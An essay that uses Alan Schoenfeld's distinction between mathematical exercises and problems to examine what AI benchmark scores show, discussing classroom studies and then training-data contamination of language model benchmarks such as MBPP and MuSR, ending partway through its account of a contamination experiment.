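# Schoenfeld's distinction between exercises and problems as a guide to testing AI systems

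## What did Schoenfeld mean by an exercise and a problem?

Researchers in mathematics education distinguish two kinds of task that textbooks usually call "problems". An exercise is a task for which the person facing it already has a method, even if the work is long. A problem is a task that the person wants to complete but has no ready method for. Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematician who became a professor of education at the University of California, Berkeley, did much to establish the distinction, especially in his book *Mathematical Problem Solving* (1985). The distinction may also help people who test AI systems. Like teachers, they can't tell from a right answer alone whether it came from a learned procedure or from working out something new.

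Schoenfeld built on the work of the mathematician George Pólya, whose *How to Solve It* (1945) described general strategies, or "heuristics", such as drawing a diagram or first solving an easier related problem. Pólya held that mathematicians guess before they prove, and that students should have the chance to do the same. In *Learning to think mathematically*, a survey of the field, Schoenfeld (1992) says that the problem-solving research of the preceding two decades was based largely on Pólya's work. In *Reflections on Problem Solving Theory and Practice*, Schoenfeld (2013) recalls that when he began this research in 1975, mathematicians who read Pólya felt that his descriptions were right, but nobody had yet managed to teach students to use the strategies effectively. The Greek course handout *Ο αναστοχασμός του Alan Schoenfeld’s σε θέματα σχετικά με την επίλυση προβλημάτων* states Schoenfeld's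 aim in English: he wanted students to be able to solve problems that he had not taught them how to solve.

By the 1980s "problem solving" was the official theme of American school mathematics, but people used the phrase for almost anything. Schoenfeld surveyed college mathematics departments in 1983 and found that their "problem solving" courses ranged from training for the Olympiads to remedial work on basic skills. To clarify the term, the 1992 survey quotes two definitions from a 1979 Webster's dictionary. In the first, a problem in mathematics is "anything required to be done, or requiring the doing of something". In the second, it is a question that is "perplexing or difficult". Schoenfeld argues that most of what schools call problems are problems only in the first sense.

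### Ploughing 32 acres

Schoenfeld works through an example from W. J. Milne's 1897 textbook, *A Mental Arithmetic*. Number 52 is to find the cost of ploughing 32 acres of land at $3.75 per acre. Milne prints the solution directly underneath. Since $3.75 is 3/8 of $10, and the ploughing would cost $320 at $10 per acre, the answer is 3/8 of $320, or $120.

The next questions are near-copies, such as the cost of 72 sheep at $6.25 a head or 88 barrels of flour at $3.75 a barrel. Milne chose each price to be a simple fraction r of a round number C, so the student can replace price × quantity with r × (C × quantity). For the sheep, $6.25 is 5/8 of $10, and 5/8 of $720 is $450. A student who has read the solution to number 52 can work down the page this way without making a single decision. Nothing changes until number 61, where a sleeping-car porter earns $37.50 a month for 16 months and the round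 number is 100 instead of 10. Even there, Milne adds a "suggestion" pointing out that $37.50 is 3/8 of $100.

Schoenfeld finds a three-part structure in the page. A task introduces a technique, the text illustrates it, and more tasks follow so that the student can practise it. This structure rests on the assumption that a student who has worked through the set has gained one more tool, and that what the student knows of mathematics is the sum of such tools. Schoenfeld calls the technique reasonable and useful, but objects to Milne treating it as the one right way to do these sums.

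Schoenfeld asked four colleagues to do number 52 in their heads, and none of them used Milne's method. Two multiplied 32 by 3 and by 3/4 and added the results (96 + 24). One subtracted 32 quarters from 32 fours (128 − 8). The last kept halving one number and doubling the other (32 × 3.75 = 16 × 7.5 = 8 × 15 = 4 × 30). Schoenfeld uses this to show how artificial Milne's page is, but it also matters for testing. All four colleagues got $120, as does a student who copies Milne's steps, so a marker who saw only the final figure could not tell how it was reached.

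A teacher can teach Pólya's strategies the way Milne taught fractions. Schoenfeld judged that most of the curricula called "problem solving" in the 1980s did this. They presented "look for a pattern when n = 1, 2, 3, 4" as one more technique and followed it with practice tasks on which it works. For example, a worksheet might ask for the sum of the first n odd numbers. The first few sums are 1, 4, 9 and 16, which readily suggest the formula n². A student who has just spent a week trying small values of n has a ready way to find that formula, though perhaps not to prove it. Finding it is routine for that student, even if the worksheet calls the task "non-routine".

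### A relation between a task and a solver

The second dictionary sense is closer to what Schoenfeld means by a problem, but it leaves out who is perplexed. For Schoenfeld, being a problem is a relation between a task and a particular person. Yeo (2007), in *Mathematical tasks*, quotes the central sentence from Schoenfeld's 1985 book, which says that being a "problem" "is not a property inherent in a mathematical task". Barabé (2025), in *Towards the Notion of Collective Mathematical Problems*, quotes an earlier version from 1983, in which Schoenfeld says that a task is an exercise if it has no surprises and the solver can finish it comfortably by familiar procedures, "no matter how difficult!"

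That bracket excludes tasks that are difficult but not perplexing, which the dictionary's "perplexing or difficult" would include. Schoenfeld's example is solving 100 linear equations in 100 unknowns without a computer. The standard method is to use one equation to eliminate one unknown from all the others, and to repeat this until one unknown is left. By hand, this takes roughly a third of a million multiplications. Schoenfeld expects to take a very long time and to agonise over the computations, but does not count the task as a problem because he knows how to get the answer. He makes the same point in a set of lecture slides, *Learning to Think Mathematically (or like a scientist, or a writer)*, with the product of two 37-digit numbers. Long multiplication breaks this into 1,369 single-digit products, and you may well make a mistake somewhere, but you know how to do it.

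A person can fail at an exercise through carelessness or fatigue, so a low success rate does not show that a task is a problem for the people attempting it. A task with a short solution can still be a problem. One of Yeo's tasks asks for the last digit of 3 to the power 2007. The last digits of the powers of 3 repeat in the cycle 3, 9, 7, 1, and 2007 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so the last digit is 7. The solution takes less than a minute to write down, but a student who has never seen a task of this kind may have no idea where to begin.

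In the 1985 book, Schoenfeld gives the example of inverting a 27 × 27 matrix (a square table of numbers), a prospect he found tedious but not problematic. He wrote that the difficulty in a real problem should be "an intellectual impasse rather than a computational one". Yeo considers giving the same matrix to a student. Many students learn the short rule for inverting a 2 × 2 matrix but never learn how to invert a larger one, so Schoenfeld's exercise would be a problem for them.

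Whether a task is an exercise or a problem can also change for one person over time. Yeo sets the task of finding the midpoint between (4, −4) and (−2, 4). A student who knows the rule averages the coordinates and gets (1, 0). A student who has not met the rule has to invent a method, but after a week of practice will have one ready. A harder task in Yeo's paper gives three corners of a rhombus, A(4, −4), B(9, 6) and C(−2, 4), and asks for the fourth, D. The neat solution uses the fact that the diagonals of a rhombus cut each other in half. The midpoint of AC, which is the same (1, 0) as in the easier task, is therefore also the midpoint of BD, and D must be (−7, −6). A student may know every procedure this solution needs and still have no method for the task, because nobody has told them that midpoints are relevant. Yeo also notes that the rhombus task is standard in Singapore textbooks,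 so it too becomes routine with practice, and places it in a grey area between exercises and problems. That seems right, because having a ready method is a matter of degree, and many test questions will fall in the middle.

Other researchers also define problems relative to the solver. Barkatsas and Hunting (1996), in *A review of recent research on cognitive, metacognitive and affective aspects of problem solving*, find no agreed definition of a problem, but several of the definitions they collect depend on who is solving it. Sweller and Low, for instance, deny that anyone can class a task as an exercise or a problem from its structure alone. Jonas Jäder of Mid Sweden University, citing Schoenfeld's 1985 work among others, distinguishes the two by whether the student already has a solution method to use or must construct one. The review also includes Davis's definition of "universal" problems,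 which are problems for everyone at a given time because nobody is known to have solved them by then.

There is more disagreement about whether a person must want to solve a task for it to be a problem. In the 1983 passage, Schoenfeld says that something is not a problem until somebody wants to solve it. Barabé treats this as one of three dimensions of the usual definition, along with uncertainty about the method and dependence on the person. Yeo would drop this requirement. A bored pupil who works at a task only because the teacher insists can be just as stuck as a keen one, and a teacher choosing tasks for a class needs to know who will be stuck. Yeo therefore calls a task a problem for any student, interested or not, who cannot proceed directly to a solution. This definition is more practical for teachers and others who set tests, but it does not distinguish students who tried and got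 nowhere from those who never tried. A tester cannot tell which happened from a blank answer sheet.

### What decides success or failure

Schoenfeld names four things that help explain whether someone can solve a problem without a ready method. One is knowledge, the facts and procedures that a person can bring to the task. Another is strategies like Pólya's, which turned out to be harder to use than they sound. "Try to solve an easier related problem" covers at least a dozen ways of making a problem easier. The solver has to think of using the strategy, know which version fits, produce some easier problems, pick a helpful one, solve it, and then make use of the result. Schoenfeld's remedy was to split each strategy into its narrower versions and teach those one by one.

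There is also monitoring, the habit of checking whether the current approach is working. Schoenfeld's lecture slides describe a class asked to integrate x/(x² − 9). Half the students substituted u = x² − 9, which solves it in a couple of lines. A quarter split the fraction into two simpler ones, and an eighth used trigonometry. Those methods can reach the answer, but they take much longer. The students who used them knew enough mathematics, but they had started on something difficult without first checking whether they needed to.

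The last of the four is belief about oneself and about mathematics. Students who have only worked exercises that take a few minutes come to think that every problem takes five minutes or less, so they give up after five minutes, even on problems they could have solved.

Schoenfeld called the four categories "necessary and sufficient" for explaining why an attempt succeeded or failed, but he had better support for "necessary" than for "sufficient". The categories are necessary in the sense that an analyst who leaves one out may miss the cause, and for each category Schoenfeld could point to attempts in which it had been decisive. He only "posited" that no fifth category was needed. The 1992 survey added a fifth, the practices of the classroom or profession in which people learn what mathematics is, although the slides include this under beliefs. Schoenfeld also notes that the early research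 was limited to one or two people in a laboratory, working for a short time on tasks he had chosen. It produced a list of places to look for the cause of a success or failure, but no theory of why people make the choices they do while working on a problem.

### From students to language models

Schoenfeld's distinction concerns people, and applying it to AI requires a few more terms. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It answers a question by producing a continuation piece by piece. Its training data is all the material it has learned from, including ordinary text, worked solutions and practice tasks with automatic scoring. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, that people use to compare models.

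A high benchmark score shows that a model gets the items right, but not whether they were exercises or problems for that model. If Schoenfeld is right, nobody can settle that by reading the items alone. Number 53 is easy to identify as an exercise for Milne's pupil, because the method is printed just above it, under number 52. For a model, the equivalent method could be anywhere in its training data, in different words or in another language. Sometimes the training data contains the test item itself, which researchers call contamination. The analogy between a pupil and a model may also fail in places, for example if models don't want anything. But we can still use it to ask, of any benchmark, what it would take for an item to be a problem for the model answering it.

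## What happens when students practise and are tested only on exercises?

In *When Good Teaching Leads to Bad Results*, Schoenfeld (1988) concluded that a tenth-grade geometry course may have done its students as much harm as good, although it went well by the usual measures. He and his assistants followed the class of twenty students in upstate New York in the 1983–84 school year. They visited at least once a week and filmed all of a two-week unit near the end of the course. The teacher was friendly, lectured little and had students present their solutions at the board. The class scored in the top 15% on the Regents exam, which New York State sets for everyone taking the course.

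Schoenfeld had gone into the classroom to find the cause of an odd result from his interviews with college students. He had asked them to prove a result about a circle and then to construct that circle with straightedge and compass. The proof shows how to do the construction, but nearly a third of the students began the construction with a guess that contradicted what they had just proved. They could do both proofs and constructions, but they saw little connection between the two.

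### Twenty-five questions in 54 minutes

In *Rethinking mathematics education*, Schoenfeld (2024) recalls a geometry class whose curriculum listed a dozen "required" proofs, one of which appeared on the exam for 10 points out of 100. One required construction was worth two points, and markers wanted no explanation, only the right arcs in roughly the right places. The textbook covered constructions about half-way through, but the department moved them to just before the exam so that students would not have time to forget them. The teacher presented each construction as a numbered series of steps, and the class spent about 90% of the unit practising. One day he called six students to the board but had only one compass, so they took turns with it for twenty minutes. Schoenfeld points out that all six could have sketched their answers at once and spent the time discussing why the constructions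 worked.

The required proofs are more instructive for test designers. Proving a theorem can be a real problem for a student who has never seen the proof. But these students knew which proofs were required, and their teachers told them to memorise those proofs. So a question that looks like a test of reasoning had become an exercise, even though its wording was the same.

In a typical week the students had homework sets of 28, 45, 18, 27 and 30 tasks. One task showed a triangle with a point marked on one side and asked for a line through that point parallel to the base. The students had already learned to draw a line through a given point parallel to a given line, so they only had to notice that the base was the "given line". On the unit test, students had 54 minutes for 25 questions, or about two minutes and ten seconds each. The teacher told them to know their constructions "cold so you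 don't spend a lot of time thinking about them". Schoenfeld's team also observed eleven other mathematics classes, and in a full year they saw no student in any of the twelve work on a task that Schoenfeld would seriously call a problem.

The team gave all twelve classes a questionnaire. One item asked how long a typical homework problem should take if you understand the material, and the mean answer was 2.2 minutes. Another asked how long it is reasonable to work on a problem before you know it's impossible, and the mean answer was 11.7 minutes. The first answer may simply describe the homework accurately, since 2.2 minutes is almost exactly the pace of the unit test. The second is more worrying, because after twelve minutes without progress you know only that you don't have a method yet. However, a few very long or very short answers could have moved that mean.

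Schoenfeld warns that students who work only on exercises may conclude that mathematics applies only to situations that can be solved in a few minutes, and that anyone who can't solve a problem quickly should give up. He writes that "we have done a serious disservice" to any student who leaves the classroom thinking this. But in the same passage he gives a role to both exercises and exploratory problems, and says that students must learn basic facts and procedures.

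A single class cannot show what caused these beliefs. The eleven other classes don't help much, because Schoenfeld used them to check that the first class was typical, and their teachers taught in much the same way. No class in the study spent the year on problems, so nobody knows whether such a class would have answered differently. The students may also have brought their beliefs from earlier schooling or from home. Schoenfeld writes in one place that students "may" develop such beliefs through their experience of mathematics, and in another that they did so as a "direct result" of the course. The study supports the weaker claim. The year of observation does provide a plausible mechanism. If nobody has ever asked students why a construction works, it isn't surprising that they don't look for the reason in a proof.

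### The army bus

Schoenfeld's evidence also includes a question from a national survey of American pupils, the third National Assessment of Educational Progress. An army bus holds 36 soldiers, and 1,128 soldiers need to get to their training site. How many buses do they need? Dividing 1,128 by 36 gives 31 with a remainder of 12. Thirty-one full buses would leave 12 soldiers behind, so the answer is 32.

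*What is Mathematical Proficiency and How Can It Be Assessed?* (Schoenfeld, 2007) reports that about 29% of pupils wrote "31 remainder 12", 18% wrote 31, 23% wrote 32, and 30% got the division wrong. So 70% did the computation correctly, but fewer than a third of those gave the right number of buses, 32. The chapter also reports that about 45,000 pupils worked the question. The 1988 paper gives that figure as the sample for the whole exam and says that the 13-year-olds got this item, so the true number was probably smaller.

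Schoenfeld blames the way schools had responded to the call for more "problem solving". They replaced pages of sums like 7 − 4 with pages of sums set in stories, such as John having 7 apples and giving 4 to Mary. Pupils soon learned to ignore the story, pick out the numbers, choose an operation and write down the result. Some teachers encouraged this by teaching "key words", such as "left" for subtraction. In interviews, some pupils said they circled the numbers and then read the question backwards from the last word, because the key word usually came near the end. This method worked almost every time, but it gives "31 remainder 12" for the bus problem. Schoenfeld doubts that any of these pupils would mention a remainder if they had to phone a bus company.

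This explanation fits the 29% who wrote "31 remainder 12" better than the 18% who wrote 31. Pupils who wrote 31 had at least dropped the remainder, perhaps by rounding 31⅓ to the nearest whole number. Some of the 29% may have understood the situation but assumed that the examiners wanted the form of answer their teachers always wanted. Schoenfeld accepts in the 1988 paper that several explanations are plausible.

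A respected mathematics educator complained to Schoenfeld that the question was unfair because such problems weren't in the curriculum. Schoenfeld calls the complaint "outrageous", but I would not dismiss what it implies about test design.

The question starts as a routine division, but pupils need one more step to reach the answer. That step distinguishes pupils who are thinking about soldiers from those who are just following the procedure.

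Some questions do not separate them in this way. The psychologist Max Wertheimer asked schoolchildren to work out (274 + 274 + 274) ÷ 3. Many who were fluent in arithmetic added the three numbers and then divided, although anyone who sees repeated addition as multiplication can write down 274 at once. Both methods give the right answer, as with Milne's ploughing sum.

### Two tests for 16,420 pupils

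Schoenfeld's 2007 chapter compares two mathematics tests that a group of Silicon Valley school districts gave to 16,420 pupils in grades 3, 5 and 7. The SAT-9, which California used at the time, was a multiple-choice test of skills. The Balanced Assessment test covered skills, concepts and problem solving. According to Foster, Noyce and Spiegel (2007), in *When Assessment Guides Instruction*, it had five longer tasks, most of which asked pupils to explain or justify their answers, and trained teachers marked it with a points scheme.

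One seventh-grade task from 2001 shows a photograph 10 cm wide and 16 cm high. A poster made from it is 25 cm wide, and pupils have to find its height. The poster is 2.5 times as wide as the photograph, so its height is 40 cm. But 63% of pupils did not treat this as a question about proportion, and most of them added instead. Adding the 15 cm increase in width to the height would give 31 cm.

The chapter reports how many pupils reached the "proficient" level on each test, which the table below calls passing.

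| | Failed skills test | Passed skills test | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Failed broader test | 29% | 22% | 51% |
| Passed broader test | 4% | 45% | 49% |
| Total | 33% | 67% | 100% |

The two tests gave the same result for 74% of the pupils. However, 22% of all pupils passed the skills test but failed the broader one, which is about a third of the 67% who passed the skills test. Of the 49% who passed the broader test, about 92% also passed the skills test (45/49). Schoenfeld concludes that success on the broader test is a reasonably good guarantee of success on the skills test, but not the reverse. His 2024 chapter splits the figures by grade, and from these the share of skills-test passers who failed the broader test works out at 31% in grade 3, 27% in grade 5 and 42% in grade 7.

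But much of this pattern would appear even if the two tests measured the same thing. Suppose they measured one ability without error, and the broader test simply had a higher pass mark. Everyone in the 49% who passed it would also have passed the skills test. Another 18% would have passed only the skills test, making up 27% of its passers (18/67), not far below the third in the real data. In any table of this kind, the gap between the two groups with mixed results (22 − 4) equals the gap between the two pass rates (67 − 49).

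Pass marks are also a matter of judgement. For the broader test, a committee reads pupils' papers and decides what counts as meeting the standard. In 2004, when California had a different state test, Foster and colleagues found that 70% of third-graders passed the broader test and 65% passed the state's. The imbalance therefore reversed, with 12% passing only the broader test and 7% only the state test. In grade 7, more pupils still passed only the state test (11%) than only the broader test (6%).

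Foster (2021), in *Student Achievement on MAC/MARS and California's State Tests*, gives the same comparison for eleven years between 1999 and 2019, and dates the figures in Schoenfeld's table to 1999 instead of 2000. The share of state-test passers who failed the broader test ranges from 12% in 2018 to 35% in 2004. The 35% is hard to reconcile with the lower figures for grades 3 and 7 in the same year, and neither source explains the difference. Because the share varies this much, it probably depends a good deal on the particular tests and pass marks. Schoenfeld's table shows that a school relying on the skills test would have counted about 3,600 pupils as proficient whom the broader test did not, but not whether those pupils lacked a separate ability or had less of the same one.

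Comparing groups of pupils can avoid this problem, because a high pass mark is equally high for both groups. Schoenfeld cites studies of pupils who followed either skills-focused or broader mathematics courses. The two groups did about equally well on tests of skills, but those on the broader courses did much better on tests of concepts and problem solving. This would be odd if the tests all measured a single ability. These studies also have a weakness, since few courses of that period had been through randomised trials, and schools that chose a new course may have differed in other ways.

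In 2003 Schoenfeld became senior adviser on mathematics to the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government programme that reviews evidence on teaching methods. By his account, the reviewers certified courses as effective without analysing what the tests in the underlying studies measured. A course could earn approval for raising scores even though nobody knew whether pupils had improved at skills, problem solving or something else. He urged the Clearinghouse to analyse the tests and resigned after it refused.

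### What you test is what you get

A test can change what students learn. Hugh Burkhardt, a designer of mathematics tests, summed this up as "What You Test Is What You Get", or WYTIWYG. Burkhardt and Pead explain in *30 Design Strategies and Tactics from 40 Years of Investigation* that the name plays on WYSIWYG ("What You See Is What You Get"), a new feature of word processors in the 1980s. Schoenfeld applies the principle to teachers, who feel pressure to teach what the test covers, and to students, who take the test as a model of what they are supposed to know.

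The National Research Council's *Measuring What Counts* (1993) describes interviews with 43 randomly selected teachers in three large school districts. When asked how standardised tests affected what they did in the classroom, the teachers most often said they had changed the emphasis of their curriculum. Some said they now taught skills as the tests presented them rather than as people use them in the real world.

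In *Common failures in strategic design*, Burkhardt (2018) explains how a test can drift towards exercises even when nobody intends it. Officials write the curriculum as a list of separate skills. Fairness then seems to require that every pupil gets a chance to show each skill, and the easiest way to do that is to ask a short question on each. In one exam question from England, the examiners split an already simple exercise into two parts, asking pupils first to factorise x² − 10x + 21, which is (x − 3)(x − 7), and then to solve x² − 10x + 21 = 0. An early version of England's National Curriculum included 40 pages of sample tasks that typically took 5 to 20 minutes each. Officials removed them, and the tests that followed used short items that took pupils 90 seconds on average.

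Burkhardt contrasts these items with a task called "Consecutive Sums", in which pupils find out all they can about which numbers are sums of consecutive whole numbers. For example, 9 is such a sum in two ways, 2 + 3 + 4 and 4 + 5, but 16 is not one at all. Someone who tries enough cases may notice that 2, 4, 8 and 16 all fail, and wonder about powers of 2. The task needs little beyond primary-school arithmetic, but Burkhardt considers tasks of this kind challenging for a good 16-year-old. Anyone who judged its difficulty from a list of the skills involved would badly underestimate it, because most of the difficulty is in deciding what to do.

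The principle also suggests a remedy. If teachers will teach to the test anyway, examiners can include tasks worth teaching to. An article in Education Week (2012) recommends a balance of short items and substantial tasks for this reason, with trained people to mark them. This costs more than machine-marked multiple choice. It also isn't a permanent fix, because teachers can drill substantial tasks too once they know which ones will come up, as the required proofs in New York show.

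### Does practice on exercises lead to problem solving?

Some critics think that Schoenfeld's distinction has led teachers to undervalue exercises. Barry Garelick, an analyst at the US Environmental Protection Agency, came across the distinction while training to become a mathematics teacher. His instructors treated students' trouble with unfamiliar problems as evidence that schools overuse exercises. In *Discovery learning in math*, Garelick writes that the students more likely lack knowledge or haven't mastered the necessary skills. He compares them to a driver who struggles to find the way through a strange city because he still has to think about how to use the clutch.

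John Sweller, who agrees with Schoenfeld that a task's structure alone doesn't make it a problem, makes a more general version of this argument. *Mathematical Ability Relies on Knowledge, Too* (Sweller, Clark and Kirschner, 2010) starts from research on chess. Players saw a position from a real game for five seconds and then tried to reproduce it. Masters placed about 70% of the pieces correctly and weekend players about 30%. When the pieces were placed at random, both groups managed about 30%. The masters' advantage therefore came from the many real positions they had memorised, along with good moves for each. Sweller and colleagues think mathematical skill is similar, and that students acquire it best by studying worked examples alongside practice. They cite many randomised experiments supporting worked examples, and say no comparable body of evidence shows that teaching general strategies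 like Pólya's improves problem solving.

This is a serious objection to some ways of teaching, but the two sides are closer than they first appear. Schoenfeld also considers knowledge essential, and he split Pólya's strategies into narrower techniques that are fairly similar to the "large number of specific mathematical problem-solving strategies" that Sweller and colleagues want students to learn. Treffers (2019), in *Direct instruction and problem solving*, complains that Sweller's theory contrasts full explanation with independent problem solving and omits the forms of flexible guidance in between.

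The evidence for worked examples is also of limited use to a tester. A worked example gives a student a method, and so turns a class of problems into exercises. A later test on the same kind of task measures how well the student learned the method, but gives little evidence of what the student would do without one. Worked examples may well still be the most efficient way to teach.

Garelick's best example comes from an honours geometry class that had just learned to use trigonometry in right-angled triangles. The teacher drew a triangle with no right angle, gave two angles and one side, and asked for the perimeter. Drawing the triangle's height solves the problem by splitting it into two right-angled triangles. One girl did this at once and explained that she drew the height of every triangle automatically, without really knowing why. Garelick takes this as proof that a mechanical habit can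 lead to a solution, and in this case it did. Other students, who had studied the same trigonometry, said they couldn't solve it because the triangle wasn't right-angled. Their teacher would not have seen this difference from another page of exercises on right-angled triangles.

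## When is a test item an exercise for a model?

Schoenfeld's definition needs little change to fit a language model, but it is harder to apply to a model than to a student. The geometry teacher in New York knew which constructions the class had practised because he had taught them, whereas people who test language models rarely know what the developer put into the training data. In *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) looked at what developers had disclosed about 30 models. Developers had disclosed enough about only 9 of them for the public to find out how far the training data overlapped with the tests. They had released the training data for 4 and published overlap statistics for the other 5.

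An item can also turn from a problem into an exercise between two versions of the same model. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 model in stages and published the training data. On ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles, the model's score rose from 18% to 28.4% and then to 32.9% over successive stages. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found that the practice tasks for the last stage included exact copies of at least 49.5% of the benchmark. Nobody could have spotted the copies from the scores, because the last stage added only 4.5 points, while the stage before it, where Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies, added 10.4. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

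### Four degrees of familiarity

MBPP is a benchmark of short programming tasks that a beginner should be able to solve. Item 125 asks for a function that takes a string of 0s and 1s and finds the largest surplus of 0s over 1s in any unbroken stretch. In 110010001, the best stretch is 001000, with five 0s and one 1, so the answer is 4. For a long string, it is quicker to keep a running total than to check every stretch. Each 0 adds 1 and each 1 subtracts 1, but the total resets to zero whenever it would become negative. Here the totals are 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, and the highest is the answer.

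How much of this a model has to work out for itself depends on what it has trained on.

| Familiarity | What the training data contain | What is left to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Same item | Item 125 and its solution, word for word | Nothing |
| Semantic duplicate | How to find a team's largest surplus of losses over wins in any run of matches | That this is the same task |
| Same type of task | Hundreds of other short programming tasks, such as removing repeats from a list | The method |
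| Known technique, new setting | How to count the ways to climb a staircase by building on the counts for shorter staircases | That the same idea helps here, and what to keep track of |

If the training data contain the item itself, a model can succeed by recall, as the New York students could with their required proofs. It may still fail, as Olmo 3 did on two thirds of the ZebraLogic puzzles after training on about half of them. Success is also largely rote if the training data contain a semantic duplicate of the item. A model that has learned the method for match results needs no other method for item 125, just as Milne's pupils could price 88 barrels of flour after reading a worked example about 32 acres.

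However, Spiesberger and colleagues use "semantic duplicate" more broadly, to include training examples that pose a more general task or supply the insight needed for the test item. Their match for item 125 was a request to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. A model that has learned to solve that problem can use a running total, but it still has to find the step of replacing the 0s and 1s with +1s and −1s. For a student, finding such a step could be the main difficulty, as it was in Yeo's rhombus task. Success after this kind of training is therefore only partly rote.

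Practice on the same type of task doesn't supply a method for the item. It helps a model as past papers help a pupil, by showing what the questions look like and what form of answer the markers accept. This can raise a score a good deal without making any single answer rote. But some types, such as the one on Milne's page, are so narrow that one method covers nearly every item, and anyone who has practised on half the page can do the other half.

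A task that calls for a known technique in a new setting is still a problem as long as nobody has told the solver which technique to use. This applies even to a model that solves item 125 with a technique from its training data. Mathematicians also solve new problems with known techniques, and if a familiar technique were enough to make a task an exercise, very little human mathematics would count as problem solving.

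A defender of the models could add that mathematicians get credit for spotting a list of numbers behind a string of 0s and 1s. A model seems to deserve the same credit if it made the connection itself. But if the training data also include a dozen tasks that turn symbols into +1s and −1s, the connection is familiar too. An evaluator would have to look at the data to tell which case applies.

### What Olmo 3 had seen

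Spiesberger and colleagues were able to search about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates. They call training on such duplicates "soft contamination". The data included a 1% sample of the text from pretraining and everything from post-training. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training covers the later stages.

They first used a language model to turn each passage and each test item into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For each item, they took 100 passages from the closest 0.1% in each of five training datasets. The smaller of two Google Gemini models then classified every pair of item and passage, and the larger one checked the pairs it had marked as duplicates.

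The search found semantic duplicates for all 257 MBPP items. It also found them for 76% of the 468 items from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and easier items were more likely to have one. ZebraLogic had many exact copies but few semantic duplicates. The search found nothing similar to MuSR, a benchmark of long murder mysteries generated from logical outlines.

Spiesberger and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds because they searched so little of the pretraining text and because the smaller judge missed some duplicates that people had identified. This is convincing for MBPP, where the single closest passage was a duplicate for about 90% of the items and roughly 40% of the close matches were duplicates, far more than the judge's errors could explain.

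The CodeForces figure is less secure. The judges could have looked at as many as 234,000 pairs (468 items × 5 datasets × 100 passages), and they confirmed 1,150. Wrongly accepting one pair in 200 would be enough to account for all of them. The team checked the smaller judge against their own labels for 190 pairs across both benchmarks, which is too few to rule out such a low error rate. About a quarter of the confirmed pairs are close copies or simple rewordings, which are easy to judge, but 63% have the same algorithm under a different problem statement, which is harder to judge. So the true share could be below 76% as well as above it.

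Developers try to remove test items from their training data, but nearly all the methods they disclose look for matching text. A common rule removes any passage that shares a run of 13 words with a test item. The match results in the table would easily pass this filter. Spiesberger and colleagues tried seven filters on the duplicates they had found. The best one, which OpenAI had used for GPT-4, looks for shared passages of 50 characters. It removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All seven filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. These figures may slightly understate how well the filters work, because the Olmo team had already filtered the data and may have removed the easiest cases.

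### Training on half a benchmark

Duplicates could be present without raising scores, so Spiesberger and colleagues tested their effect. They split each of three benchmarks in half and finetuned Olmo 3 (gave the finished model some extra training) on one half. In some runs they used exact copies of the items, and in others they used semantic duplicates they had made. For MuSR, for example, they kept the logical outline of a murder mystery and generated a new story from it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for Olmo 3 to learn from.

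They then tested the model on the original items from both halves and on a related control benchmark. They call it shallow generalisation if the model improves on the unseen half but not on the control. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using the most heavily altered MuSR duplicates and the simple paraphrases of ZebraLogic.

| Benchmark | Before | After exact copies (seen / unseen half) | After semantic duplicates (seen / unseen half) | Control, before and after semantic duplicates |
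|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 87.5 / 87.9 | 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

On MuSR the gain was as much as 22 percentage points, and it made no difference whether the model had trained on duplicates of the items it faced. On ZebraLogic, training on paraphrases barely helped, and training on more heavily altered puzzles lowered the score by almost 9 points. On MBPP, exact copies helped mainly with the copied items, which suggests recall. Semantic duplicates helped both with items that had duplicates in the training data and with items that did not. They also raised the score on the control, another programming benchmark called HumanEval, by 12 points, a gain that is not shallow by the study's definition.

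The model gained equally on both halves of MuSR, although the training set contained no duplicates of items in the unseen half. For those items, it had only 125 other murder mysteries or new versions of them, which are the same type of task. The experiment therefore shows more about how much practice on a type can help than about the effect of duplicating particular items. The team also finetuned Olmo 3 on the passages in its own data that were closest to MuSR items but weren't duplicates, and the score hardly changed. This rules out an effect of similar subject matter, but not an effect of practising murder mysteries in general, because the Olmo data had none. A group trained on freshly generated mysteries, unrelated to any test item, would have helped to separate the effect of general practice from that of duplicates.

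Some of the gain probably came from the worked solutions. In a shorter run with a weaker teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, Olmo 3 reached about 82% instead of 87%. Olmo 3 may have been learning a good method for going through the evidence against two suspects. If so, the unseen mysteries were at least partly exercises after the training, even though none of them had a duplicate.

The controls are the weakest part of the study, as Spiesberger and colleagues admit. For MuSR they used TrueDetective, another benchmark of mysteries, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% when guessing would give about 24%. A model could get much better at detective stories and still score near chance on a test that is far too hard for it. For ZebraLogic they used a set of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. The study has good evidence that practice on half of MuSR raises the score on the other half, but only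 weak evidence that the improvement is limited to MuSR. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend controls on which the model already scores well above chance.

### A realistic amount of contamination

Practicing on half a benchmark is a lot, so the team also tried a smaller amount. They estimated that 4 in every 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given MBPP item (40% of the 0.1% closest to it). They then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 items. A clean run used only the ordinary examples.

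After ten passes through the data, the contaminated version of Olmo 3 scored 11.4 points higher than the clean version on unseen items. The lead was 9.9 points for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for its Qwen3.5-9B. The contaminated Olmo 3 had no lead after five passes, and about half of the final gap arose because the clean version's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

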